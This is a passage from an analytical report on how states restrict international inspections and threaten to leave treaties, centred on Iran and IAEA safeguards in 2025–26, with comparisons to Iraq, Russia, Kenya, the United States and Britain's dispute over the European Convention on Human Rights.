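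Inspectors had less access in 2026 than in the autumn of 2025. In January the IAEA warned that without reports and visits it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Iran replied that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The attacks that began on 28 February stopped inspections again, and inspections resumed in June only at Bushehr, which has three of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities. According to the agency's report of 13 November, which Tabnak published, inspectors had visited none of the other 19 since the attacks began.

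### The unverified uranium

The most worrying gap concerns uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is technically a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran had supplied and the plants' past output. Nobody has been able to update the figure since. The Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, carried by Naharnet, says that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of this size, but the evidence does not show how much Iran has now.

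Inspectors should normally check such material every month. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, within that time. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. A stock of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. This is consistent with Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

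On 13 June 2025 Araghchi wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer, but the agency has received no account of the material since. According to Davenport, Iran had probably moved the uranium enriched to 60 per cent to tunnels at Isfahan that were too deep for the American strikes to destroy. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around the tunnel entrance, though such images cannot show what the vehicles are carrying.

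Suppose Iran now let the inspectors in and showed them about 399 kilograms. The missing 42 kilograms might be under rubble, have leaked from a damaged container, or have gone to a secret workshop. That is less than a tenth of the stock, but it would contain about one significant quantity. An unbroken record would show roughly when and where the amount had changed, and without one the inspectors would have much less to check Iran's explanation against.

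Inspectors could weigh the uranium again if Iran presented it, but they cannot go back and count centrifuges that left a workshop in 2022. The IAEA therefore treats some of its gaps in knowledge as permanent and others as urgent.

| What the IAEA needs to know | Last verified | Could it recover the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge production | February 2021 | No |
| Heavy water production and uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | No |
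| Uranium enriched to 60% | May–June 2025 | Partly, if Iran reports it and inspectors can measure it |
| Fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Never | No record exists |
| Bushehr power station | October 2026 | Inspections continue |

These gaps are more serious in combination. Before the war Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in its three operating enrichment plants, and the agency cannot tell how many others it had made. Iran announced a fourth plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but cancelled when the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where it is. A government with hidden uranium enriched to 60 per cent, spare centrifuges and an uninspected plant could in principle finish enriching the uranium quickly.

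There is no public proof that Iran is doing so. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its bombed facilities, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

### Safety, secrecy and the duty to admit inspectors

The IAEA and Western governments hold that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement by itself. UN News (2025) reports that Grossi responded to the 2025 law by saying that a domestic decision did not alter Iran's obligations under the NPT. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) spoke for France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. She accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections but said there was no longer any "technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out. This strictness is justified because a state that could suspend inspections whenever it felt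 threatened could do so just when other states most needed to know what it was doing.

Iran says safe access is "materially impossible" while it is under attack, and Najafi blamed the war for the loss of continuity of knowledge. The Western reply does not fully answer the safety concern, because nuclear safety covers dangers such as radiation, and an inspector in a tunnel at Isfahan would also risk being caught in another air raid. American aircraft were still striking Iran in November 2026.

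Danger does not explain which sites Iran has kept closed. Inspectors worked at Bushehr in early June 2026, although attacks that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran then refused them access to the Tehran research reactor and a laboratory, both undamaged in the 2025 war. Iran could also send the written report that its safeguards agreement requires without anyone entering a bombed building.

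Iran's stronger objection is that such a report would have to give the location of the uranium, which the governments that bombed Iran's plants want to know. According to Naharnet, Iran complained in a letter to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and said that nobody should be able to misuse what inspectors learn. The Board had given Iran further grounds for concern in November 2025, when it asked Grossi to include the locations of the uranium in his quarterly reports, which go to every member of the Board, including the United States.

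Neither Najafi's statement nor the letter as reported contains evidence that inspection data guided the earlier strikes, and the locations of the main enrichment plants had been public for years. But the location of a hidden uranium stock is more sensitive, and Iran can fear a leak without proof that one has happened before. The agency could perhaps meet part of this concern by verifying the uranium and leaving its location out of the reports.

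Grossi has sought a compromise. He told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that returning to the Cairo arrangement could help, and his November report encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). But he cannot meet Iran's current demands. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. At the Board's meeting that week, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot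 demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

### Iraq and Russia

Iraq could not resist inspections in the 1990s by threatening to leave a treaty, because the Security Council had ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and long-range missiles after the 1991 Gulf War. A UN commission called UNSCOM carried out many of the inspections. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors, and the commission withdrew most of the others. All of them, including the Americans, returned about a week later after Russian mediation. Iraq then kept inspectors out of its presidential sites until the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated special rules for visiting them in February 1998. It restricted inspections again in August, ended all cooperation on 31 October, and backed down two weeks later, hours before American air strikes were due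 to begin.

Iraq repeatedly backed down just in time to make force look unnecessary. In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing it, and the inspectors left. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days to punish the obstruction, and UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq's security services, which makes Iran's present worry harder to dismiss.

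The lost knowledge also hurt Iraq. American and British leaders took the gaps in the record as a sign of hidden weapons and used this as one of their arguments for invading in 2003, but they found no stockpiles.

Russia could have left New START, the 2010 agreement that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but it restricted inspections instead. The treaty allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, which the two governments paused in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that Western travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. It then postponed a meeting on the dispute. The US State Department found Russia in non-compliance in January 2023, and on 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He said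 it made no sense to admit American inspectors after Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian bomber bases with what he claimed was Western help.

New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, and the United States called Putin's suspension of the treaty legally invalid. Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons, which meant keeping the treaty's restraints on American forces while shutting American inspectors out of Russian bases. The United States could respond by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors. The IAEA can't respond this way when Iran restricts inspectors, because Iran conducts no inspections that the agency could refuse.

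### Why gradual restriction is harder to answer than notice

When a state gives notice that it will leave the NPT, the three-month waiting period gives other governments a deadline for responding. There is no such deadline when a state stays in the treaty and restricts inspectors' access. Enforcers face a series of separate disputes, such as one about cameras and another about the list of approved inspectors, and each time they have to decide whether the dispute justifies a crisis.

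It was also hard to call most of Iran's early steps illegal. Iran had never ratified the Additional Protocol. The cameras it removed in 2022 had been installed under a deal that the United States had already left, and the safeguards agreement allowed it to reject particular inspectors. The IAEA objected that Iran had no right to drop modified Code 3.1, but few people outside the field had heard of this technical rule. Iran's suspension of cooperation in July 2025 plainly conflicted with its safeguards agreement, but by then Iran could cite a war as justification.

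The bargaining model helps explain why the enforcers were patient for so long. Suppose full inspection is worth 8 to them and each restriction takes away 1. After the first restriction, they could win back 1 by demanding full access, but they would lose the remaining 7 if the state left. They should make the demand only if the chance of exit is below 1/(1 + 7), or about 0.13. After six restrictions, they could win back 6 and have only 2 left to lose, so the threshold rises to 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75.

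Enforcers who reason this way will be cautious while they have a lot to protect and bolder once most of it is gone. Something like this seems to have happened with Iran. European governments shelved a mild resolution in 2021, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026, when inspectors had almost no access left. The model overstates the change, because leaving the treaty would also end Iran's promise not to build nuclear weapons, and that promise does not lose value as inspectors lose access.

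Iran also led the enforcers to expect that criticism would reduce their access. It cut access after the Board's votes of June 2022 and November 2025 and after the Western criticism of September 2023. Between these cuts it restored some access, as in Tehran in the autumn of 2025. In its statement for the sponsors of the 2026 referral, the UK government complained that the Board's patience had not led to better cooperation. That is fair over the whole period, but a few extra inspections before a meeting can make a vote look badly timed.

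A state can cut inspectors' access only until there is none left. Iran has little access to cut beyond Bushehr, and barring inspectors from there too would risk its Russian fuel supply. To raise the pressure again, it may have to turn to formally leaving the treaty, which could be part of why calls to do so grew louder in late 2026.

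## Laws that order or authorise a government to leave

By the end of October 2026, members of Iran's parliament had drawn up at least ten proposals for leaving the NPT, according to the Lebanese news report *إيران تدرس الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي* (Lebanon24, 2026). In early December there was still no public report of a vote on any of them. If one became law, the government could tell the IAEA that it had no choice but to leave. Other governments would find that more alarming than a minister's remark, if they believed it.

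### Why tied hands can help

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom. He imagined a house buyer who signs a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than keep the house has to accept that price.

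Schelling applied the same reasoning to governments. If an executive is free to make the best deal it can, the other side will expect it to concede. But if a law fixes its position, and the legislature plainly won't meet in time to change that law, its negotiators can hold firm and the other side can see why. The danger is that both sides may commit themselves to incompatible positions and end in a deadlock neither wanted.

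The political scientist Robert Putnam took this further in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), describing a negotiator as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must approve the result. He called the range of deals those people would accept the "win-set". A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can say that he would gladly agree but his parliament would never allow it. But if the win-set is too small, there may be no deal both countries can approve.

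Putnam was mainly concerned with ratification, where nothing happens if parliament does nothing. Under a law that orders withdrawal, however, the state leaves unless somebody acts to stop it. Suppose that without such a law the enforcers would put the chance of exit at 0.5, as in the bargaining model. A law that forced the state out whenever they went ahead with enforcement would raise the chance to 1. But if they think there is a 90 per cent chance that the country's leader would set the law aside and decide as he would have done without it, their estimate is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55.

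How far a law binds a government depends on its trigger, its deadline, its wording and who can block it. The trigger should be something the enforcers can see and avoid, such as a vote at the IAEA. The deadline has to give them time to respond without letting the government put off the decision indefinitely. "Shall" leaves a government less discretion than "may", but a strict order still does little to bind it if one person can suspend the order without facing consequences.

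### The Iranian law of December 2020

Iran's parliament passed its strictest nuclear law days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. The law gave the remaining members of the 2015 deal two months to restore Iran's banking links and oil exports. If they failed, the government had to stop applying the Additional Protocol. The law also ordered the atomic energy organisation to produce at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent each year, whatever other countries did. It made it a crime for officials to refuse to carry it out.

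President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law, saying it would harm diplomacy, but carried it out. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and stopped applying the protocol on 23 February.

The law's deadline was badly chosen for bargaining. The sanctions that mattered most were American, and Joe Biden became president only 34 days before inspections were due to shrink. His administration could hardly have negotiated and lifted the sanctions in that time, so the law worked more as an instruction to Iran's government than as a threat to the United States. Rouhani later blamed the law for preventing a deal before he left office in August 2021. He had an obvious interest in blaming parliament, but this is the sort of failure one would expect from Putnam's theory.

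The law still left the government some discretion. Rouhani's officials used it to agree the temporary monitoring arrangement with Grossi. Lawmakers thought this illegal and voted to refer Rouhani to the judiciary. Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, told the two sides to settle their differences but insisted that the government carry out the law. The arrangement survived. Parliament could therefore compel the president to act, but it did so with the backing of Khamenei, the only person who could have stopped it.

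The law also did not order the government to leave the NPT. In autumn 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a prominent conservative, suggested that parliament should halt the application of the treaty. Yaghoub Rezazadeh, a member of parliament's national security committee, replied that the earlier legislation had dealt with cameras, inspectors and monitoring and had never mentioned leaving, Tabnak reported.

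### The suspension law of June 2025

Iran's parliament passed the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA by 221 votes to none, with 223 members present. Mehr News Agency's *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي* (2026), an Arabic-language report from an Iranian agency, lists conditions for resuming cooperation. Nuclear sites and scientists would have to be safe, other countries would have to respect Iran's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and Iran would have to enjoy its rights under the NPT, including enrichment on its own soil.

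In practice, this law gave the executive more freedom than the 2020 law, although it looks stricter because it applied at once and nobody voted against it. It set no date for a final decision and left the timing to the Supreme National Security Council, whose members include the president and senior commanders. About ten weeks after Pezeshkian signed it, his foreign minister agreed the Cairo arrangement with Grossi without parliament having to repeal anything.

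The IAEA could not have met the conditions by itself, so they were poor terms for a bargain with the agency. But Iranian negotiators could cite the law when they wanted to refuse a visit and the council's discretion when they wanted to allow one, which was probably more useful to them than a rigid order.

### The bills to leave the NPT

The bill of March 2026 would declare Iran's exit from the treaty, repeal a 2015 law that put the nuclear deal into effect, and support new partnerships on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries, such as members of the BRICS group. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* took this description from a post by Malek Shariati, one of the bill's sponsors. The sponsors gave it "triple urgency", the fastest of parliament's procedures. But parliament had not met since the American and Israeli strikes began, according to Iran International's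 *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Two days later, a member of the national security committee said the bill could pass soon, perhaps in a virtual session, according to Iran International's *Iran lawmaker says NPT exit bill could pass soon* (2026).

It did not pass that spring. On 20 September another lawmaker, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, told parliament that a triple-urgency bill was with its presiding board and needed the speaker's approval before an open session could consider it (Mehr News Agency's *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*). The deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said members would debate the bill on the day it reached the floor (Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана рассмотрит проект выхода из ДНЯО в срочном порядке*). On 4 October a member of the presiding board said withdrawal was "on the table of parliament" (Zee News' *Is Iran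 getting closer to its first nuke?*). In early November Haji Deligani was still asking Nikzad to put his bill on the agenda, and said it had been signed and ready for more than a year.

Triple urgency governs how fast parliament deals with a bill only after the bill reaches the floor, so the speaker and the presiding board can hold back a bill that most members support without anyone having to vote against it.

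Iranian politicians disagree in public about who would decide. Rezazadeh said that parliament would, subject to the Guardian Council's approval, and that the procedure gave the Supreme National Security Council no set role, though the matter might also go there. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the same committee, said in September that Iran would not leave, and cited instructions from "higher officials", according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). In his view, Iran should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon, and even debating withdrawal could harm the country.

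The committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said on 23 November that leaving required "a state-level decision" and that parliament would supply the legal framework, by urgent procedure, once the Islamic Republic had made that decision (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Rezazadeh was probably describing the formal procedure and Azizi how it works in practice. Azizi's account deserves more weight because it fits the long delay and because a committee chairman has little reason to understate parliament's power. The Assembly of Experts' deference to the leader in its November statement also supports his account.

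Azizi also weakened the bills as a means of pressure by saying publicly that parliament was waiting for permission. That made it harder for an Iranian diplomat to use Putnam's argument and claim that parliament was about to force the government out of the treaty.

The bills are also poorly designed for bargaining with the IAEA. As Shariati described it, passing the March bill would have been a decision to leave, with no condition that the enforcers could meet to prevent it. They would still have had the treaty's notice period to change Iran's mind.

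The pro-government academics' draft law, under which Iran would leave the NPT automatically after another attack, comes closer to Schelling's device. But it is aimed at the United States and Israel and would not affect the IAEA's choice. It would also let an enemy decide when Iran left, which a leader who wanted to choose the moment himself would have good reason to dislike.

### Exit conditions in Russia, Kenya and the United States

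Russia's parliament attached conditions when it approved the START II treaty in April 2000. The United States and Russia had signed START II in 1993 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons and ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The ratification law listed events that would entitle Russia to withdraw, including an American exit from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The law also kept START II from entering into force until the US Senate approved several related agreements, which the Senate never did.

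The trigger in the Russian law was American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which was clear and easy for the United States to avoid. But President George W. Bush wanted missile defences more than he wanted START II. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II. The law permitted Russia to do this but did not require it. Russia gave up little, because START II had never come into force. Three weeks earlier, the two presidents had signed another nuclear arms treaty with looser terms. Russia's threat was therefore credible but too small to change American policy.

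On 5 September 2013, days before the International Criminal Court began trying Kenya's deputy president, Kenya's National Assembly passed a motion to leave the court's founding treaty and asked for a bill within thirty days. A motion is much weaker than a law because it only expresses parliament's opinion. Parliament had passed a similar motion in December 2010. Neither led to a withdrawal law or a notice of withdrawal, and Kenya stayed in the treaty. Leaving would not have ended the trials, because under the treaty a state that leaves still has duties in cases that have already begun.

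In the United States, the 1994 law that approved membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets Congress reconsider that approval every five years. The administration must report on the costs and benefits of membership, and any member of Congress may then propose a resolution to withdraw approval, under rules meant to prevent delay. The resolution must pass both chambers, and the president can veto it. The House of Representatives rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

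This procedure starts on set dates regardless of what the WTO does, so the organisation's judges can't avoid a vote by ruling more gently. The large majorities for staying also reassured other members more than they alarmed them. A plan that President Clinton agreed with the Republican senator Bob Dole in 1994 would have been more threatening because it tied the threat directly to enforcement, but Congress never passed it. Under the plan, a panel of American judges would have reviewed WTO rulings against the United States, and three findings within five years that the WTO had overstepped its powers would have opened the way to a vote on leaving.

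### The American law against leaving NATO

A legislature can also restrict a government's power to leave a treaty. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. The provision, part of the defence authorisation act for 2024, also forbids spending money on a withdrawal that lacks this approval. Before this law, a president could threaten to leave on his own authority, but allies can now reply that he would need votes he probably doesn't have.

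They can't be sure the law would hold. The US Constitution explains how the country joins treaties but not how it leaves them, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a case on that question without answering it. Congress had placed a weaker restriction on leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It required 120 days' warning before the government gave notice of leaving. In 2020 the Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and its lawyers later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

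The law doesn't prevent a president from withdrawing troops from Europe or casting doubt on whether he would defend an ally, and these can do much of the damage that leaving NATO would.

### When such laws bind

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Order or permission | Who could block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2020 law | Sanctions not lifted | Two months | Order to reduce inspections | Supreme leader | Carried out |
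| Iran, 2025 law | None; applied at once | None | Order, with discretion over its end | Security council, supreme leader | Applied, with exceptions |
| Iran, March 2026 bill | None | None | Would declare exit | Speaker, Guardian Council, supreme leader | No reported vote by early December 2026 |
| Russia, 2000 law | Several, including US exit from the ABM Treaty | None | Permission to leave | President | Used in 2002 |
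| Kenya, 2013 motion | None | Thirty days for a bill | Request for a bill | Government, parliament | No law and no notice |
| United States, WTO vote | Calendar | Every five years | Permission to vote | Either chamber, president | Rejected in 2000 and 2005 |

Only the Iranian law of 2020 made a government do something that it had publicly opposed. The law had a fixed date, a clear order and personal penalties for officials, and the supreme leader wanted it carried out. The steps it ordered were also fairly easy to reverse at first, which made them less frightening to approve. No legislature in these cases passed a law that made its government withdraw from a treaty that was in force. The sample is small, but the likely reason is that leaders want to keep such a serious decision for themselves.

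A bill or motion may still be evidence that withdrawal has wide support, so that a leader who chose it would meet little resistance at home. Iran's bills suggest this, although a lawmaker risks very little by signing one when he expects the speaker to hold it back. They are much weaker evidence of whether the leader will choose to leave, which is what the enforcers most need to know.

A law that binds a government also makes it harder for that government to keep its side of a bargain. Under the 2020 law, Iran's government had to bring a proposal to parliament before it could return to its commitments, even if the other countries had lifted their sanctions. The enforcers then have to trust the legislature as well as the government, and may decide they would gain too little by giving way.

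## Russia and the United Kingdom against the European human rights system

Russia threatened to leave the European human rights system in 2019 and recovered the voting rights it had lost there. By late 2026, two of Britain's main parties had promised to take the country out of the European Convention on Human Rights if they came to power.

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. Ten states founded the Council in 1949, and it now has 46 members. People who have tried their national courts without success can take a complaint under the Convention to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. States must obey the Court's final judgments, and the Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, checks whether they do. The Committee cannot force a government to obey, but it can pass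 resolutions and, as a last resort, suspend or expel the state. The Council also has a Parliamentary Assembly, made up of delegations from national parliaments, which elects the Court's judges and the Council's Secretary General.

Article 58 of the Convention, reproduced in Lexploria's *Article 58 Denunciation*, lets a state leave once it has been a party for five years. The state must give six months' notice, twice what the NPT requires, but need not give reasons. It remains answerable for anything it did before its exit took effect, as under the Vienna Convention's general rule. A state that ceases to be a member of the Council also ceases to be a party to the Convention.

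Greece is the only state to have left the European human rights system by giving notice. Its military government announced its departure in December 1969, when the other members were about to suspend it over torture and other abuses. Greece rejoined in 1974, after the dictatorship fell.

### Russia's boycott and return

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Assembly took away the Russian delegation's right to vote and renewed the sanction the following year. The delegation walked out, and from 2016 Russia sent no delegation. Russia kept its seat on the Committee of Ministers, and Russians could still bring cases to the court.

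In 2017 Russia also stopped its payments to the Council. It owed about €33 million a year, roughly 7 per cent of the budget. It had already paid about a third of the 2017 bill, so by the end of 2018 it was withholding some €55 million, before interest.

Withholding its contributions put time pressure on the dispute, because the Council of Europe's Statute lets the Committee of Ministers suspend a member that does not pay, and by June 2019 Russia had not paid for two years. If the Committee used this power, the other governments would be pushing Russia out. Russia then threatened to leave if its delegation could not take part in that month's votes on a new Secretary General and new judges, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Cleared to Return to Europe's Top Rights Body* (2019).

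The Committee of Ministers had said in May that all members should be able to take part in both bodies on an equal footing. Strasbourg Observers (2019), a legal blog, objected that the Committee had no power to tell the Assembly how to function. But the Assembly gave way on 24 June, by 118 votes to 62 with 10 abstentions. It waived its rule that delegations must present their credentials in January, so that Russia could present its own mid-year. It also resolved that a challenge to a delegation's credentials could no longer deprive members of their right to vote, speak or be represented.

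Two days later the Assembly confirmed the Russian delegation with full powers, by 116 votes to 62 with 15 abstentions, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Returns to European Rights Body After 5-Year Suspension* (2019) reported. It rejected amendments, mostly from Ukrainian and British members, that would have imposed some sanctions, according to Ukrinform's *PACE ratifies credentials of Russian delegation*. According to the Council of Europe's *PACE ratifies Russian delegation's credentials* (2019), the Assembly asked Russia in return to release the Ukrainian sailors it was holding, help bring to justice those who had shot down Flight MH17, and end abuses against LGBTI people, especially in Chechnya. None of these was a condition of Russia's return. Russia paid its 2019 contribution within days.

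### The argument over giving way

The main argument for readmitting the delegation was that Russians would keep access to the court. More than a fifth of the applications pending at the end of 2018 were against Russia, and many of the applicants had no other recourse. Several Russian human rights groups wanted their country to stay for this reason. The Assembly's majority added that it could hold Russian politicians to account only if they were present.

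Ukraine answered that the reasons for the sanctions remained, since Russia still held Crimea and was still supporting a war in eastern Ukraine. It warned that readmission would "discredit" the Council's authority to guide its other members. The Ukrainian delegation left the session in protest, as did those of several other countries, including Poland, Georgia and the Baltic states.

Both sides had a good point, but they were concerned with different losses. An exit would have hurt individual Russians at once. The damage to the Council's authority was harder to see and would fall on people in other countries who might one day need its sanctions to be effective. The Assembly had also given up a penalty for all future cases. It could still reject a delegation outright, as it did with Azerbaijan's in January 2024, but it could no longer try the milder penalty first.

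It is uncertain whether Russia would have left the Council of Europe, because the Assembly never tested the threat. Russia had stayed for five years without votes in the Assembly, which suggests that it valued membership, perhaps for the respectability or for its seat on the Committee of Ministers. But its non-payment had forced a decision, and its leaders may have preferred leaving to being suspended.

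### What Russia did next

In January 2020 the Assembly confirmed the Russian delegation again, by 96 votes to 44 with 7 abstentions. The website of the Assembly (PACE) lists the steps that members credited to Russia in the six months since its return, including the release of the sailors and some progress on the Minsk agreements, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Russia had freed the sailors in a prisoner exchange that Ukraine's new president negotiated directly, so its return to the Assembly probably had little to do with their release.

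Its record on judgments did not improve in the same way. In *Catan* (2012), the court held Russia responsible for the treatment of pupils in Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova that depends on Russian support. The authorities there had closed schools that taught in the Latin alphabet. According to Ziarul de Gardă's *The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe reiterates Russia's obligation*, the Committee passed three interim resolutions in 2014 and 2015 about Russia's failure to carry out the judgment, a fourth in September 2020 and a fifth in September 2023. Russia had therefore disobeyed the judgment before, during and after the boycott.

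Russia also gave itself legal grounds for refusing to comply with the European Court of Human Rights. A 2015 law allowed Russia's Constitutional Court to declare the European court's judgments unenforceable, and in 2020 Russia wrote a similar power into its constitution. In February 2021 the European court told Russia to release the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from prison because his life was in danger, but Russia refused.

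Russian applicants still benefited from the extra time. The court delivered hundreds of judgments against Russia between its return and its expulsion, and Russia commonly paid the compensation in ordinary cases even when it would not change its laws. This was roughly what supporters of readmission had promised. They had also hoped that a seat in the Assembly would make the Russian government more answerable, but there is almost no evidence that it did.

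### Expulsion in 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Committee of Ministers suspended Russia the next day. On 15 March Russia gave notice that it was leaving the Council. Under the Statute the notice would have taken effect only at the end of the year, but the Committee expelled Russia on 16 March with immediate effect. Like Greece in 1969, Russia announced its exit when it was about to lose its place anyway, so it could no longer gain anything by threatening to leave.

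Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, six months after its expulsion. It must still carry out judgments about its conduct before that date, and the Committee of Ministers still supervises this, according to the Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR rulings*. But in June 2022 Russia passed laws to ignore any judgment that took effect after 15 March 2022. In July 2025 the court ruled for Ukraine and the Netherlands over Russia's conduct in Ukraine and the destruction of Flight MH17. Agence Europe's *Moscow must be held accountable for destruction of flight MH17* (2025) calls that judgment "a dead letter in Moscow".

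Article 58 thus preserved Russia's legal obligations without giving anyone a way to enforce them. Other governments have set up a separate claims process. According to the Council of Europe's *Volume of Decisions* (2026), a register of damage from the war had received close to 150,000 claims by May 2026. By then, 35 states and the European Union had signed a treaty to create a commission to decide them. If a departed state will not cooperate, enforcing its surviving obligations seems to require a process like this, and preferably money that the enforcers can reach.

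### Prisoners' votes in Britain

The United Kingdom helped found the Council of Europe and was the first state to ratify the Convention. Its longest quarrel with the court began in October 2005, when the judges ruled in *Hirst* that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners broke the Convention. The court objected that the ban took no account of the offence or the length of the sentence, but it did not say that all prisoners must have the vote.

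Successive governments did nothing, and in February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. David Cameron, then prime minister, said the idea of prisoners voting made him feel physically ill. In 2012, in a case against Italy, the court confirmed its ruling but left states wide freedom over which prisoners to bar from voting.

In late 2017, the British government offered to make clear that prisoners on temporary release could vote. It did this by changing its guidance, without asking Parliament for a new law, and expected about a hundred people to benefit at any one time. The Committee of Ministers accepted this and closed the case in December 2018, although nearly everyone inside a British prison still could not vote.

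The enforcers certainly gave way, but the exit threat was probably not the main reason. Some Conservatives had talked of leaving, and in 2014 their party proposed leaving if the Council would not accept its plans for British human rights law. By the time of the settlement, though, the Conservatives had promised to stay for that parliament. Britain had resisted mostly by not complying for twelve years. It suffered little for this because the Committee was unwilling to use a stronger penalty against a state that obeyed most other judgments.

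### The British parties and migration

The later dispute is about removing people from the country. In June 2022 the Strasbourg court's intervention stopped the first flight under a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. Britain's Supreme Court ruled the plan unlawful in 2023. Ministers complained that they could not deport people who had no right to stay because of Article 3 of the Convention, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and Article 8, which protects private and family life.

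Reform UK, an anti-immigration party led by Nigel Farage, promised to leave the Convention, and the Conservatives under Kemi Badenoch adopted the same policy in October 2025. On 17 November 2026, PoliticsHome's *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR* reported that the party was asking its sitting MPs to sign a pledge supporting the policy. Badenoch then extended the demand to every Conservative candidate at the next election, according to Storey's *Tory candidates standing in next general election must pledge to leave ECHR*. Lee Anderson, Reform UK's chairman, claimed that 25 Conservative MPs had previously criticised leaving and would not sign. Cameron, by then an adviser to Badenoch, had called her "absolutely right", according to the Ukrainian news site European Pravda.

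Andy Burnham's Labour government wants to stay in the Convention. In September 2026 its Northern Ireland secretary, Chris Bryant, promised to "stand by" both the Convention and the Good Friday Agreement (Self, 2026, *Chris Bryant*). That agreement, which ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland in 1998, commits Britain to giving people there access to the courts for breaches of the Convention. The Conservatives deny that leaving the Convention would break the agreement. Leaving would also end cooperation on policing and extradition under Britain's trade deal with the European Union.

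*Patchwork Quilts and Threadbare Solutions*, a paper by dissenters in the Conservative Party, argues that leaving the European Convention on Human Rights would solve none of the asylum system's problems. It points instead to unresolved appeals, which rose from 7,000 in early 2023 to 51,000 by the end of March 2025.

For now the threat depends on an election that need not take place until 2029. A YouGov projection from September 2026 gave the Conservatives 130 seats and Reform UK 123, according to *Großbritanniens Premier Burnham will Wahlrecht ändern* in the right-wing German paper Junge Freiheit. Their combined 253 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons would be well short of a majority. A projection so far ahead is a poor guide, but it suggests that exit is far from certain.

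If the two parties did win, their pledges would make it difficult to back down, because candidates who had signed one to get on the ballot could hardly tell voters that they had only wanted better terms. But as with Iran's 2020 law, the same commitment gives other governments less reason to offer those terms.

### From an open letter to the Chişinău Declaration

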